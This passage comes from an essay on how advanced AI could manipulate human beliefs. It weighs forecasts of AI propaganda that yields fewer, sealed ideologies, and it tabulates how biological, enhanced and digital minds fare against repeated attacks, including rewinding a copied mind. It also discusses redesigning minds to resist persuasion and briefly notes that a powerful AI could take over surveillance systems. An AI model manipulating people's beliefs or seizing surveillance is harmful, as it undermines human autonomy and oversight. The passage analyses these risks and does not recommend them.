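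The evidence is inconclusive. Dai pointed to local policy debates in which people judged arguments by the speaker's race or sex, and to friends who were certain that the 2020 American election had been stolen. A few bad years in one country can't show that a decline is permanent. But Christiano's observation that societies rarely backslide for good is also weak evidence, because past societies recovered while competing with their neighbors, and his plan would remove that pressure.

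If the plan works, Christiano expects many people to go on living recognizable lives, raising children and changing their moral views gradually, while AIs do the competing in the background. He originally imagined this lasting at least ten years, and perhaps a generation, before the most important decisions. He later conceded that biological humans might not get that long.

### Fewer ideologies, or sealed ones

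Kokotajlo's account of persuasion concerns the nearer future, but it suggests what communities might look like by the time they could separate. He thinks persuasion tools may improve faster than countermeasures. These include chatbots, news feeds, programs that coach a human persuader on what to say next, and possibly drugs that make people more suggestible. In the past, propagandists waited months for unreliable signs of what had worked, and the public gradually learned to recognize their tactics. A system that holds millions of conversations gets feedback immediately, while the public still learns slowly.

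Kokotajlo expects a gradual and fairly modest decline in how well societies reason, rather than the world going mad, but small advantages can compound. If one ideology grows 10 percent faster than its rival in each round of recruitment, then after 50 rounds it will have grown 117 times as much. The largest ideologies would also have the most money and data for building better tools, which they could use on their own members to prevent splits. He therefore predicts fewer and more powerful ideologies.

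So far this hasn't happened on the scale he feared. In 2021 he wrote a forecast in which, by 2026, AI propaganda had helped divide the internet into a few territories, each with its own technology and permitted opinions. He agreed in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had basically got this wrong. He added that AI propaganda might still be as influential as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or might hardly matter. A divided internet, however, would be hard to overlook.

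The forecast failed because getting people's attention has been difficult so far, not because AI is unpersuasive. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes AI's persuasive advantage over expert humans as decisive. Nobody knows how long attention will remain an obstacle.

Shlegeris expects some communities to seal themselves off. AI could write a religious community ten thousand novels as gripping as any bestseller, teach its children calculus without mentioning evolution, and watch every message for signs of doubt. Isolation would be much easier if nobody needed a job. Parents would have good reason to want it, since the outside world would be full of manipulation. He imagines homeschooled children a thousand years from now still learning that the Earth is only thousands of years old.

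Some of his friends reply that people would choose to correct their beliefs if they thought about it carefully. Shlegeris doubts this, because many people care more about particular beliefs than about being right in general. If one AI told them their faith was unfounded, they would switch to another. A community of such people might never suffer a successful attack on their minds, but its children would never get to hear a good reason to leave.

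### Humans, enhanced humans and digital minds

| | Biological human | Enhanced human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying an attack | Slow, and the target remembers | Slow, unless the attacker controls an implant | Very fast if the attacker can rewind the mind |
| Repairing a weakness | Takes years of education, or a filter outside the brain | May take only an upgrade | Takes an edit, which friends could test on a consenting copy |
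| Recovering from capture | Needs time, friends or new evidence | May also need the manufacturer's help | Needs a clean saved copy and someone willing to restore it |
| Must rely on | AI helpers | AI helpers and the manufacturer | Whoever runs the hardware |

Digital minds have both the best and the worst prospects for keeping their autonomy. One that ran in a secure computing environment, with protection against being reset to an earlier state, could repair its weaknesses faster than any human could. Without that protection, an attacker could try a billion approaches in secret, resetting the mind after each one so that it remembered nothing.

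Biological humans are safer from this kind of attack today because nobody can copy them. Technological maturity would remove much of that advantage. An attacker who could scan a woman's brain, or build an accurate enough model of her from records, could rehearse on the copy and approach her only once. She would need to protect her brain data as carefully as a digital mind protects its code.

Enhanced humans might reason better, but so might their attackers. Enhanced humans would also face more unfamiliar situations, some of them created by their own new abilities. Dai argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that human values probably fail on unusual inputs, as machine-learning systems do. If so, these situations could be dangerous.

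### Redesigning a mind to resist attack

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves", because hunting every possible attacker requires surveillance that a powerful AI could take over. Kokotajlo replies that hunting attackers is sometimes the only option. Societies prevent murder mostly by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armor all day. Defenses for minds may also change the minds they are supposed to protect.

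Suppose a woman gives money to any stranger with a sad enough story. A designer could add an alarm that makes her pause when someone has probably tailored a story to her, remove her sympathy for strangers, or fix her values permanently so that no story could change how much she gives. With the alarm, a story could still move her after she has thought about it. Removing her sympathy would protect her from swindlers, but she would also ignore people who really needed help, and her friends might feel they had lost her. Fixing her values would preserve her current generosity along with any moral mistakes she has already made.

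Many changes would be harder to judge, because someone would have to decide which of her reactions are weaknesses and which are part of her character. Writing her values down first would help a designer, but people tend to neglect whatever a written list leaves out. A school that judges students by their average grade, for example, can overlook curiosity. Dai hopes that a better theory of philosophical reasoning would help people tell moral mistakes from moral progress, but Shlegeris expects many people to reject any theory that contradicts a belief they care about.

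Even a long series of small, careful improvements could change a person as much as an attack would. Christiano wants people to change their own natures very gradually, one piece at a time, and to keep checking the results.

She might reasonably say that she is still the same person if she understood each change, accepted it freely and could undo it. An alarm that she can switch off comes closest to meeting those conditions. But her acceptance isn't free if everyone who refuses the latest redesign soon falls victim to an attack. She would then be changing her character to withstand attacks, so her attackers would have shaped her values even if none of their messages had reached her.
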